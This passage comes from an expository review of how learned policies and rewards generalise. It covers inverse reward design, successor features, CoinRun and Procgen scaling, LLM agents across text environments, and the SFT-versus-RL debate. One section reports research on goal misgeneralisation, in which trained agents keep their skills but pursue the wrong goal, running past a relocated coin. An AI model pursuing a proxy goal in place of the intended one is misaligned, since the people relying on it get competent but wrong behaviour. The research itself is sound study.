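With the uniformly diverse set, the variety of the demonstrations mattered more than whether the learner kept a reward or a policy. Taking environments in turn instead of using only one reduced the reward learner's loss by 83%, from 18.18 to 3.15. Among learners with varied demonstrations, keeping a reward instead of the robust policy reduced the loss by only 36%, from 4.91 to 3.15. Among learners with demonstrations from one environment, both rewards did worse than the cloned policy.

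This last result agrees with Fu and colleagues' maze, where the unrestricted reward also did slightly worse than the policy. Villin and colleagues let the reward take a separate value for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, so demonstrations from one environment leave much of it undetermined. A planner can compound the resulting errors by steering towards any state with a mistakenly high reward. A cloned policy repeats outdated actions but avoids this problem because it doesn't use the reward. This probably explains why it did better, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

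Rewards and robust policies both did less well on the arbitrarily diverse set. The robust policy did worse than a simple clone, as did both rewards learned from one environment. GAIL's reward did worst by far, probably because a successfully trained discriminator contains little that a planner can reuse. The reward learned from environments taken in turn had a loss of 19.59, only slightly better than the clone's 20.01. The reward had a clear advantage only when the algorithm chose its environments carefully, with a loss 37% below the clone's.

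Whether a reward beat a policy in these results depended on the demonstrations. A reward learned from well-chosen, varied demonstrations beat every policy in the table. But copying the behaviour would have worked better for someone with demonstrations from only one environment and no reason to restrict the reward. Copying would also be competitive if the training environments were all equivalent. In such a set, all of Villin and colleagues' methods performed similarly on the training environments.

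Because the scores are worst cases, they don't show which method does best on average. They matter most to someone who wants to avoid a disaster in any single warehouse. Someone who cares about total deliveries might still be right to choose a method that does very badly in one warehouse.

Villin and colleagues also tested their method of choosing environments on sets of 100 small mazes, in which an agent earns rewards for waiting at one of three goals. The version that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another. Their proof requires a cycle through all the environments, but leaving it out gave better results in both kinds of experiment.

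### A written reward on terrain nobody considered

Both sets of experiments use the true reward, which is correct everywhere by construction, but a reward written by a person may not be. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer imagines a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass and writes a reward that works well on it, but the robot's actual map is 5% lava.

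The designer never thought about lava, so the written reward has no sensible value for it. In one version of the experiment, each kind of terrain produces a different pattern of 50 sensor readings, and the designer fits a formula that gives about 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The formula also gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises this reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

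Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the map they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the list of weights in the written reward, and $w^*$ is the list that reflects what the designer really wants. A robot following the written reward on the designer's map $\tilde{M}$ would take the path $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along that path. The parameter $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

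Suppose one of the features counts lava cells. No path on the designer's map crosses lava, so the count is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight in $w^*$ is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. The written reward is evidence about dirt and grass but not about lava, so the robot should remain as unsure about lava as it was before.

How the robot plans under this uncertainty also matters. In the following invented example, each step gives a reward of −1. A route across one lava cell takes 6 steps and a detour takes 10, and three reward values for lava are equally likely.

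| Value of a lava cell | Total for the lava route | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +20 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average drives across the lava, as it would without any uncertainty, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning for this reason, whereas Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging. In the blocked corridor, unlike here, both rules sent the agent the right way. Averaging would also choose the detour if the robot initially believed that unfamiliar terrain is more often harmful than valuable, so the choice between the rules depends partly on what one is willing to assume.

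Their method reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions of Lavaland, where the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain. It also avoided lava when the robot had only the 50 sensor readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

In another version of the experiment, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched on the designer's map. On the new map, one sensor identified some cells as the target while the other identified them as grass. The literal robot could go to one of these cells if it was closer, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

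Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the robot assigns some probability to weights close to the true ones.

Lavaland matters for Ng and Russell's claim because it shows that even a reward written by the designer, rather than inferred, can fail in an unfamiliar place. Russell argued that rewards are robust because the task stays the same when the environment changes. The designer's goal does stay the same, but the formula the designer wrote covers only the situations the designer thought of.

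### What replanning costs

A cloned policy is ready to use as soon as it has been fitted to the demonstrations. In Villin and colleagues' random environments, 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each contain 10,000 actions, and cloning needs little more than counting how often the expert took each action in each state. The researchers then used the same policy in all 1,000 test environments.

Replanning required a separate policy for each test environment. With $H$ steps, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the planner needs on the order of

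$$H\,|S|^2\,|A|$$

operations, which comes to $100 \times 20^2 \times 5$, or 200,000. All 1,000 environments need about 200 million, which takes a laptop around a second. The planner also used the exact transition probabilities of each new environment, which somebody would have to measure in a real warehouse.

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of states. A warehouse with 1,000 positions and four movements needs about 400 million operations for one plan. If the state must also include a second robot's position, there are a million states and planning takes a million times as many operations, unless the planner takes advantage of each movement leading to only a few places. The ant's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list its states, and Fu and colleagues had to run reinforcement learning again for the damaged body.

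Learning the reward takes even more computation. Villin and colleagues' algorithm improves its estimate in 100 steps, and each step computes a policy for every environment used so far, so one estimate with ten environments requires 1,000 policies. The version that chooses its environments makes a new estimate after every demonstration, so 100 demonstrations can require nearly 100,000 policies. This was practical because each policy took very little computation. Villin and colleagues suggest that a single policy that takes the dynamics as an input could spread the computation over many environments.

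Inverse reward design has a similar problem, since evaluating a candidate reward requires planning to find out how a robot would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this planning as a bottleneck.

Whether replanning is too expensive depends on how often the world changes. Suppose a new plan costs 1 in the units of the break-even formula. If the robot makes 10,000 deliveries before anyone moves a shelf, replanning adds 0.0001 to the cost of each delivery. If something changes after every tenth delivery, it adds 0.1, twice the total running cost of the general policy in that example. Planning time can matter more than money, because a plan that takes an hour to compute is fast enough for shelves that move at night but too slow when a person steps into the aisle.

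### Successor features

Some methods avoid replanning for each new goal by storing predictions about where a policy leads. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of each state, $r(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w$. The features $\phi(s)$ might record whether the robot is at a particular loading dock or on a wet floor, and the weights $w$ state how good or bad each feature is. The successor features $\psi$ of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy:

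$$\psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Because the weights are the same at every step, they can be taken outside the sum. The expected return $Q$ is then a simple product:

$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a) \cdot w$$

Suppose the parcel robot is at a junction and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it turns left, it reaches dock X on the second step. If it turns right, it crosses a wet patch on the first step and reaches dock Y on the third. With features for X, Y and wet floor, in that order, the successor features are $(0.9, 0, 0)$ for left and $(0, 0.81, 1)$ for right.

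| Goal | Weights $w$ | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to X, avoid wet floors | (10, 0, −1) | 9 | −1 |
| Deliver to Y, avoid wet floors | (0, 10, −1) | 0 | 7.1 |

The robot can switch from one goal to the other by multiplying the same stored numbers by new weights, without practice, search or a new plan.

Suppose someone blocks the left corridor with a shelf. The stored features for turning left are still $(0.9, 0, 0)$, so the robot still predicts a return of 9 for a delivery to X, but it will drive up to the shelf and earn nothing. A longer, five-step route to X through the wet patch would have a true value of $10 \times 0.9^4 - 1$, about 5.6, but the robot would still choose the blocked corridor. The weights are still correct because X is still the right destination, so changing them would only misstate the goal.

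The equation from which a program usually learns $\psi$ shows why this happens:

$$\psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\phi(s') + \gamma\,\psi(s', a')\right]$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy takes in the next state $s'$. The equation contains the dynamics $T$ but not the weights. When the dynamics change in one state, the predictions become wrong there and in every earlier state from which the policy would reach it. The program then has to collect new experience and relearn those predictions.

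Each policy has its own successor features, so a robot that has only learned routes to X and Y can't combine them into a good route to a third dock. Recent methods therefore train a family of policies, one for each possible list of weights, along with their successor features. This takes more training than a single task, but afterwards the robot chooses each action with a network it already has. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning, where "zero-shot" refers to new goals, usually with unchanged dynamics.

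*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind that learns its own features from recorded movements without rewards. One network represents the robot's situation for control, another represents the aspects of a state that a goal might depend on, and a third predicts the successor features of each policy in the family.

At test time, a user supplies examples of states with their rewards. The program uses linear regression to find the weights that best fit these examples, then selects the corresponding policy. With 50 features, this means solving 50 equations with 50 unknowns, which takes negligible computation compared with training a policy.

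Bagatella and colleagues tested the method on 65 tasks across 13 datasets of simulated walking, navigation and object handling. It matched or outperformed the best earlier zero-shot methods, and did particularly well when the policy saw only camera images. However, the regression can represent only goals that are weighted sums of the learned features. If those features don't distinguish a fragile parcel from a sturdy one, no choice of weights will make the robot handle the two differently.

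The three approaches have different costs when something changes:

| What the agent keeps | Work for a new goal | Work for new dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned policy | New demonstrations | New demonstrations |
| A reward and a planner | A new reward and a new plan | A new plan, based on the new dynamics |
| Successor features for many policies | A regression on examples of the reward | New experience and further training |

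The TD-JEPA experiments tested new rewards, so they don't measure how much performance successor features lose when the dynamics change. The equation for $\psi$ implies that successor features adapt poorly to new dynamics, but the size of the loss will depend on where the change occurs and how often the robot passes through there.

Further training may at least take less computation than starting again. Bagatella and colleagues found that reusing their learned representations for ordinary reinforcement learning gave better results than either the zero-shot policies or training from scratch. If a shelf is moved, a warehouse robot could keep its general description of the warehouse and relearn only where its actions lead.

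## Experiments that vary the range of training environments

Varied demonstrations helped Villin and colleagues' learners. Other researchers have tested the effect of variety more directly by keeping the learning algorithm the same, changing how many environments it trains in or which ones, and measuring how well the policy performs in other environments.

### How many levels it takes

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The player has to get from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right, and dies on touching an obstacle. The researchers trained each policy for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply with a new level in every episode. The scores are percentages of levels solved.

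| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the small network, the gap shrank from 33 points to less than 2, but about a third of the reduction came from a fall in the training score. The deeper network's training score hardly fell. With only 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better than the small one, so it helped only once there was enough variety to learn from. With 4,000 levels, it did better on new levels than the small network did with an unlimited supply.

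Training on more levels took no more steps. The policy with unlimited levels encountered about 2 million of them, so at a similar pace a policy with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels about 125 times. The comparison between networks is less even because the deeper network needs more computation per step. Cobbe and colleagues found that an even larger network performed better still, but that further increases in size brought diminishing returns and could greatly increase training time.

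Policies needed more training levels to generalise in harder games. In a version of CoinRun with several coins scattered across platforms, policies trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels the scores were 10.4 and 8.9, and with 409,600 both were 15.2. The training score fell and then rose, which the researchers attribute to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder ones. In a set of random mazes, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels closed only at about 128,000 levels.

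Making the policy's actions more random during training also improved scores on new levels, and by more than standard methods for reducing memorisation did. But learning was slower, so training ran twice as long, for 512 million steps.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. They found that closing the gap between training and test performance could take as many as 10,000 levels. They also made the network two and four times wider, giving it about four and sixteen times as many parameters. Wider networks needed fewer steps to learn and generalised better, while the small network from the CoinRun experiments almost completely failed to learn. As before, they compared networks trained for the same number of steps rather than with the same amount of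 computation.

In another test, each policy played a fixed sequence of levels and advanced only when it completed one. The policies became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Training on one game for 200 million steps took about 24 GPU-hours and 60 CPU-hours, so one run of all 16 games takes about 384 GPU-hours. An easier setting needs about an eighth as much compute. These results are from 2019 and use PPO, and methods such as LEEP have since scored higher in some of the games.

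### A skilled agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

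In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent, which indicates how often a player picks up the coin in passing.

The training levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and reaching the end therefore earned the same reward in every level, and more training on such levels could not have separated the two goals. The problem resembles the hidden bonus at A in the open corridor, except that here the learner had the correct reward throughout. A policy can therefore fail to pursue what the reward describes even when the reward is correct during training.

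When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it, though the incentive to do so was tiny. Suppose a policy never dies, always runs to the end and picks up a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. If each coin is worth 10 and 2% of levels have random coins, the policy averages a reward of 9.91, so it loses less than 1% of the maximum by ignoring the coin. The change needed no extra training steps, but somebody had to notice that the coin's position might matter, much as Lavaland's designer would have had to think of lava.

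In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

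Sometimes it isn't clear which behaviour would be correct in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state, and in CoinRun the critic learned a different wrong goal. It gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was visible. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate fell. A planner that relied on the critic's values would probably have stopped at the wall, and it wouldn't have looked for the coin.

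To separate misdirected skill from plain failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The sum on the left is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing one of the possible goals $R$. The sum on the right is the probability of the path if the agent is following a fixed rule $d$, which reacts to what is in front of the agent without any goal. In both, $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or rule. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and, on average, the goal-based explanation makes its paths more probable than the rule-based one does. On a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to paths that led to the goal's old location, and 7% to paths that mostly wandered.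 The researchers constructed these paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger worlds.

An agent can therefore be competent without being useful. The usual generalisation gap wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent does well on new levels with the coin at the end. Its competence can even make things worse. A parcel robot that gets lost leaves its parcel in an aisle, but one that has learned to go to the east dock will deliver every parcel there, including those addressed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues' runs took about 30 GPU hours each, whether or not the coin's position varied during training.

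### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A language model can also serve as a policy, reading a description of the situation and writing its next action. Companies often train such agents in a few simulated environments and then use them in many others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which training environments least harm performance in other environments.

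The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and four text environments. WebShop simulates an online shop, ALFWorld simulates household chores, and SciWorld simulates laboratory experiments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so before reinforcement learning they trained it on examples from every environment except Sokoban.

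The table shows changes in success rate, in percentage points, relative to this warmed-up model. It also gives the two properties Liu and colleagues used to explain the differences. The average length of an observation, in characters, measures how rich in information the environment is, and the average number of actions in an attempt measures how much planning it requires. A failed attempt counts as 50 actions.

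| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other three | Observation length | Actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All 12 scores in unseen environments fell. They fell least after training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which combine long observations with long attempts. They fell more after training on WebShop, which has long observations but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld, which has short observations.

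Four environments are very few for testing a two-factor explanation, and Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as indicative rather than conclusive. The measure of planning is also hard to separate from difficulty. Because failures count as 50 actions, the environments with the longest attempts are those where the warmed-up model succeeded least often, so difficulty alone might explain part of the pattern.

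Another possible explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more. To test this, the researchers trained longer on the two best environments. After 300 updates instead of 150, the Sokoban model gained 68.4 points at Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld model gained at ALFWorld. Its average loss elsewhere was 4.7 points, still less than 6.7. But the SciWorld model's loss rose from 2.2 to 4.0 points after 240 updates, so some of SciWorld's apparent advantage came from the model having learned less.

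Realism didn't explain the ranking. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, while Sokoban is an abstract grid. Yet the Sokoban model succeeded in 13.0% of SciWorld tasks and the ALFWorld model in 10.0%. Both did worse than the warmed-up model, which scored 18.0%, and with longer training the Sokoban model scored 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld model. The result is therefore better evidence that training in a realistic environment doesn't prevent a decline elsewhere than that training on Sokoban helps with SciWorld.

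Liu and colleagues then changed one of the two properties directly. In WebShop, Sokoban and ALFWorld, they added irrelevant text to the observations in about half the training episodes, for example that the wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. They started both from the warmed-up model and from one that had only had brief reinforcement learning in WebShop. Of the 15 scores in unseen environments, 11 rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Scores in the training environments rose or fell by at most 4 points. One of the largest gains was in ALFWorld after training in WebShop, where the score rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. This was the only score to exceed that of the starting model.

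This is good evidence that distractions help, and they are easy to add, but it is weaker evidence that information richness is the reason. ALFWorld has by far the shortest observations, so it should have gained the most from longer ones, but it gained the least on average, 1.9 points compared with 2.9 for Sokoban and 3.7 for WebShop. Practice at ignoring irrelevant text may matter more than the amount of text.

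The way the model chose its actions mattered more than the distractions did. In the main experiments it wrote out its reasoning before each action. When the researchers turned this off, a warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in only 1.0% of WebShop tasks, down from 30.5%. Sokoban shows the trade-off most clearly:

| Warmed-up model trained in Sokoban | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
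|---|---|---|
| Gain in Sokoban | +35.7 | +60.7 |
| Success in ALFWorld | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| Success in WebShop | 34.0% | 25.8% |
| Success in SciWorld | 13.0% | 7.8% |

Without reasoning, the policy was cheaper to run and much better at the task it had practised, but worse at everything else. Not every comparison came out this way. Several scores in Sokoban itself were higher when a model trained elsewhere did not reason. (The paper also reports falls of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate, so the raw rates are a better guide.)

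The warm-up made the model forget less about WebShop but more about Sokoban, which the warm-up examples didn't cover. After training in Sokoban, the warmed-up model's success rate in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while that of the model without the warm-up fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. After training in WebShop, the warmed-up model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's score stayed at about 12.5%.

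The main runs all had 150 updates, but Liu and colleagues didn't equalise computation across them. An episode could last up to 50 actions in ALFWorld but only 15 in WebShop or Sokoban.

### When more environments help

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study also used WebShop and ALFWorld, and added SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

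Training carried over well within an environment but much less well to other environments. Practising only the easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in one environment raised scores in that environment by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but scores in the other environments rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

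Even so, these small changes were mostly improvements, whereas Liu and colleagues found losses. The results differed even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.6 to 34.3 but lowered that of Liu and colleagues' warmed-up model from 38.3 to 30.5, possibly because the latter had already been trained on WebShop and so had more to lose. The models and training settings also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

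In Xi and colleagues' results, training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, because both tasks reward good search queries. Training in BabyAI lowered that score from 28.6 to 10.3, because the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI can supply at each step. The list was always there in training, just as the coin in CoinRun was always in the same position.

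Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. Scores in the three remaining environments rose by an average of 3.8 points, barely more than the 3.4 from training in one. The choice of environments made far more difference than adding a second. ALFWorld followed by SearchQA raised the other scores by an average of 15.1 points, while ALFWorld followed by WebShop lowered them by 4.9. The second stage began after the first had converged, so the average gain was small even though the pairs provided more computation as well as more variety.

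Broader training reliably improved performance in the added environments. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only in TextCraft, and it kept almost all of its WebShop score. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. If developers know where an agent will work, adding those environments to its training is therefore safer than relying on transfer from others.

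Training also meant that agents needed less computation in a familiar environment. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model took 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8 and wrote about a quarter as much text.

### Does copying memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

Supervised fine-tuning, the language-model counterpart of behavioural cloning, trains a model to copy example responses. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful attempts. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter model that can read images.

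One task was a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was street navigation, which used compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers also changed the city and the colour of the cards. Both methods started from the same model and used equal computation when the rules changed.

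| Task and change | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
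| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. The 1.3% score is so low that the model was probably still giving compass directions, which the new rule doesn't accept. Without an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, however, every reinforcement learning run failed because the original model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. Giving the model more chances to check and revise its answers also helped. With the same total computation, the score for the new card values rose by about 0.5 points when the model had one attempt and by 6 points when it had ten.

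Chu and colleagues trained models with both methods on a single rule, so their experiment compares the methods at one narrow range of training. In several replies, researchers argue that this narrowness was the problem. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to instructions that never changed during training. They varied the instructions, the same remedy as moving the coin, and included worked reasoning in the examples. Supervised fine-tuning then matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

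Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, instead blame the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning increases the logarithm of the probability $\pi(y)$ that the model gives to each word $y$ of an example, and the gradient of that logarithm is

$$\nabla \log \pi(y) = \frac{1}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \pi(y)$$

The fraction $1/\pi(y)$ gives a word with probability 0.01 a weight of 100, as if the model earned a large reward for copying the words to which it assigned the lowest probability. Wu and colleagues multiply the objective by $\pi(y)$, which cancels the fraction. This changes one line of code, and it improved results on difficult mathematics, programming and image tasks.

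*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the original claim and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the difference. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the claim used very different conditions, such as short training or examples without long reasoning, and that many of them measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it gained new ones. The same distinction applies to Liu and colleagues' results. By October 2026 a survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concluded that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit of the method.

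The most careful comparison of computation is by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but the comparison was unequal because reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts per problem.

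Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the set of examples in stages. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, supervised fine-tuning nearly matched that method's general reasoning score. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which may still contain useful steps, brought the two methods level, and they then also used the same amount of computation to update the network. A separate test suggested that the larger set helped for reasons beyond the extra computation. Larger sets contained more of the rare ways of solving a problem, and the models used these more often on other kinds of task, so the benefit here too seems to have come from variety.

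Part of what these tests measure as generalisation may be the ability to give answers in the expected form, which is simpler than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 10%, the model trained on single solutions from a larger model scored 1.1%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. A score as low as 1.1% suggests that the first model wasn't giving its answers in that form.

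Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the examples came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained and 10% came from a larger model. A comparison that matches only the compute used to update the network leaves out the compute used to produce those examples, which includes the whole reinforcement learning run. Training several models on the same examples would spread that compute across them, but Hou and colleagues also found that examples can work better when they come from a model similar to the one being trained, so a set made for one model may be less useful for another.

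## Experiments that vary how much a policy computes

A policy can spend more or less computation on each action. Ghugare and colleagues proved that on some contrived tasks, every policy that computes for less than a certain time fails. They also trained policies on puzzles and simulated robots to find out whether extra computation helps on less contrived tasks.

### One block applied many times

In most neural networks, more computation also means more parameters, because every extra layer brings its own. Ghugare and colleagues separated the two with a network whose middle part is a single block that runs $N$ times in a row with the same parameters. The block has a memory $c$, a list of numbers that starts at zero. On each pass it computes a proposed new memory $I_i$ and a gate $f_i$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and mixes old and new:

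$$c_{i+1} = f_i \odot c_i + (1 - f_i) \odot I_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Where the gate is 0.9, the memory keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% of the new one. After the last pass, a final layer turns the memory into an action. Ten passes through the block take ten times as much computation as one pass, with no additional parameters.

In 25 of the 31 tasks, the policy learned navigation or object handling from a fixed set of recordings. Four others were versions of a game about carrying boxes to targets, and two were Lights Out at different sizes, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips its neighbours and the player tries to reach a target pattern. Going from one pass to ten raised success up to tenfold on the harder box-carrying and object-handling tasks. In the games and puzzles, performance often peaked at five passes. Navigation improved only slightly.

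The comparison networks were a plain one with about as many parameters as the repeated block and a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers. The residual network had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. The table gives success rates at the end of training, on the same kind of task the policies trained on:

| Training task | Block repeated ten times | Residual network | Plain network |
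|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out, 4 by 5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Lights Out, 3 by 3 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Four boxes, moved between neighbouring quarters | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |

The striking result for the larger Lights Out puzzle is a training-task score, so it doesn't measure generalisation. The amount of computation alone can't explain it, since the residual network used more. Computing by repeating one operation seems to suit this puzzle, since solving it also consists of repeating one operation.

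The tests of generalisation used problems that take more moves than any in training. For example, a policy trained with one or two boxes out of place had to deal with four, and one trained to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The repeated block beat the plain network on all these tests and the residual network on most of them (four out of six according to the paper's text, four out of five according to a caption). On a 4-by-4 Lights Out puzzle, the other networks hardly ever succeeded. The rules stayed the same, so these tests measure how well a policy handles longer problems, not changed dynamics.

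The design of the block mattered too. Extra passes helped much less when the researchers repeated an ordinary residual block instead. An LSTM, an older block that also has gates, did slightly better than theirs but took twice as long to run and had twice as many parameters.

### When the extra passes matter

Ghugare and colleagues also measured how much an agent loses by computing less for a while. Suppose an agent normally uses five passes, and let $v_5(s)$ be its value from state $s$. It uses one pass for the next $n$ actions, collects rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, arrives in state $s_n$, and then goes back to five. The value of compute is the difference:

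$$\text{VoC}_n(s_0) = v_5(s_0) - \left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^n v_5(s_n)\right]$$

For example, suppose an agent starts in a state worth 8, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It makes three hasty moves, earns no reward and ends up in a state worth 6. The value of compute is $8 - 0.9^3 \times 6$, or about 3.6. If the three moves had been as good as those it would have made with five passes, it would have reached a state worth about 11, and the value of compute would have been zero.

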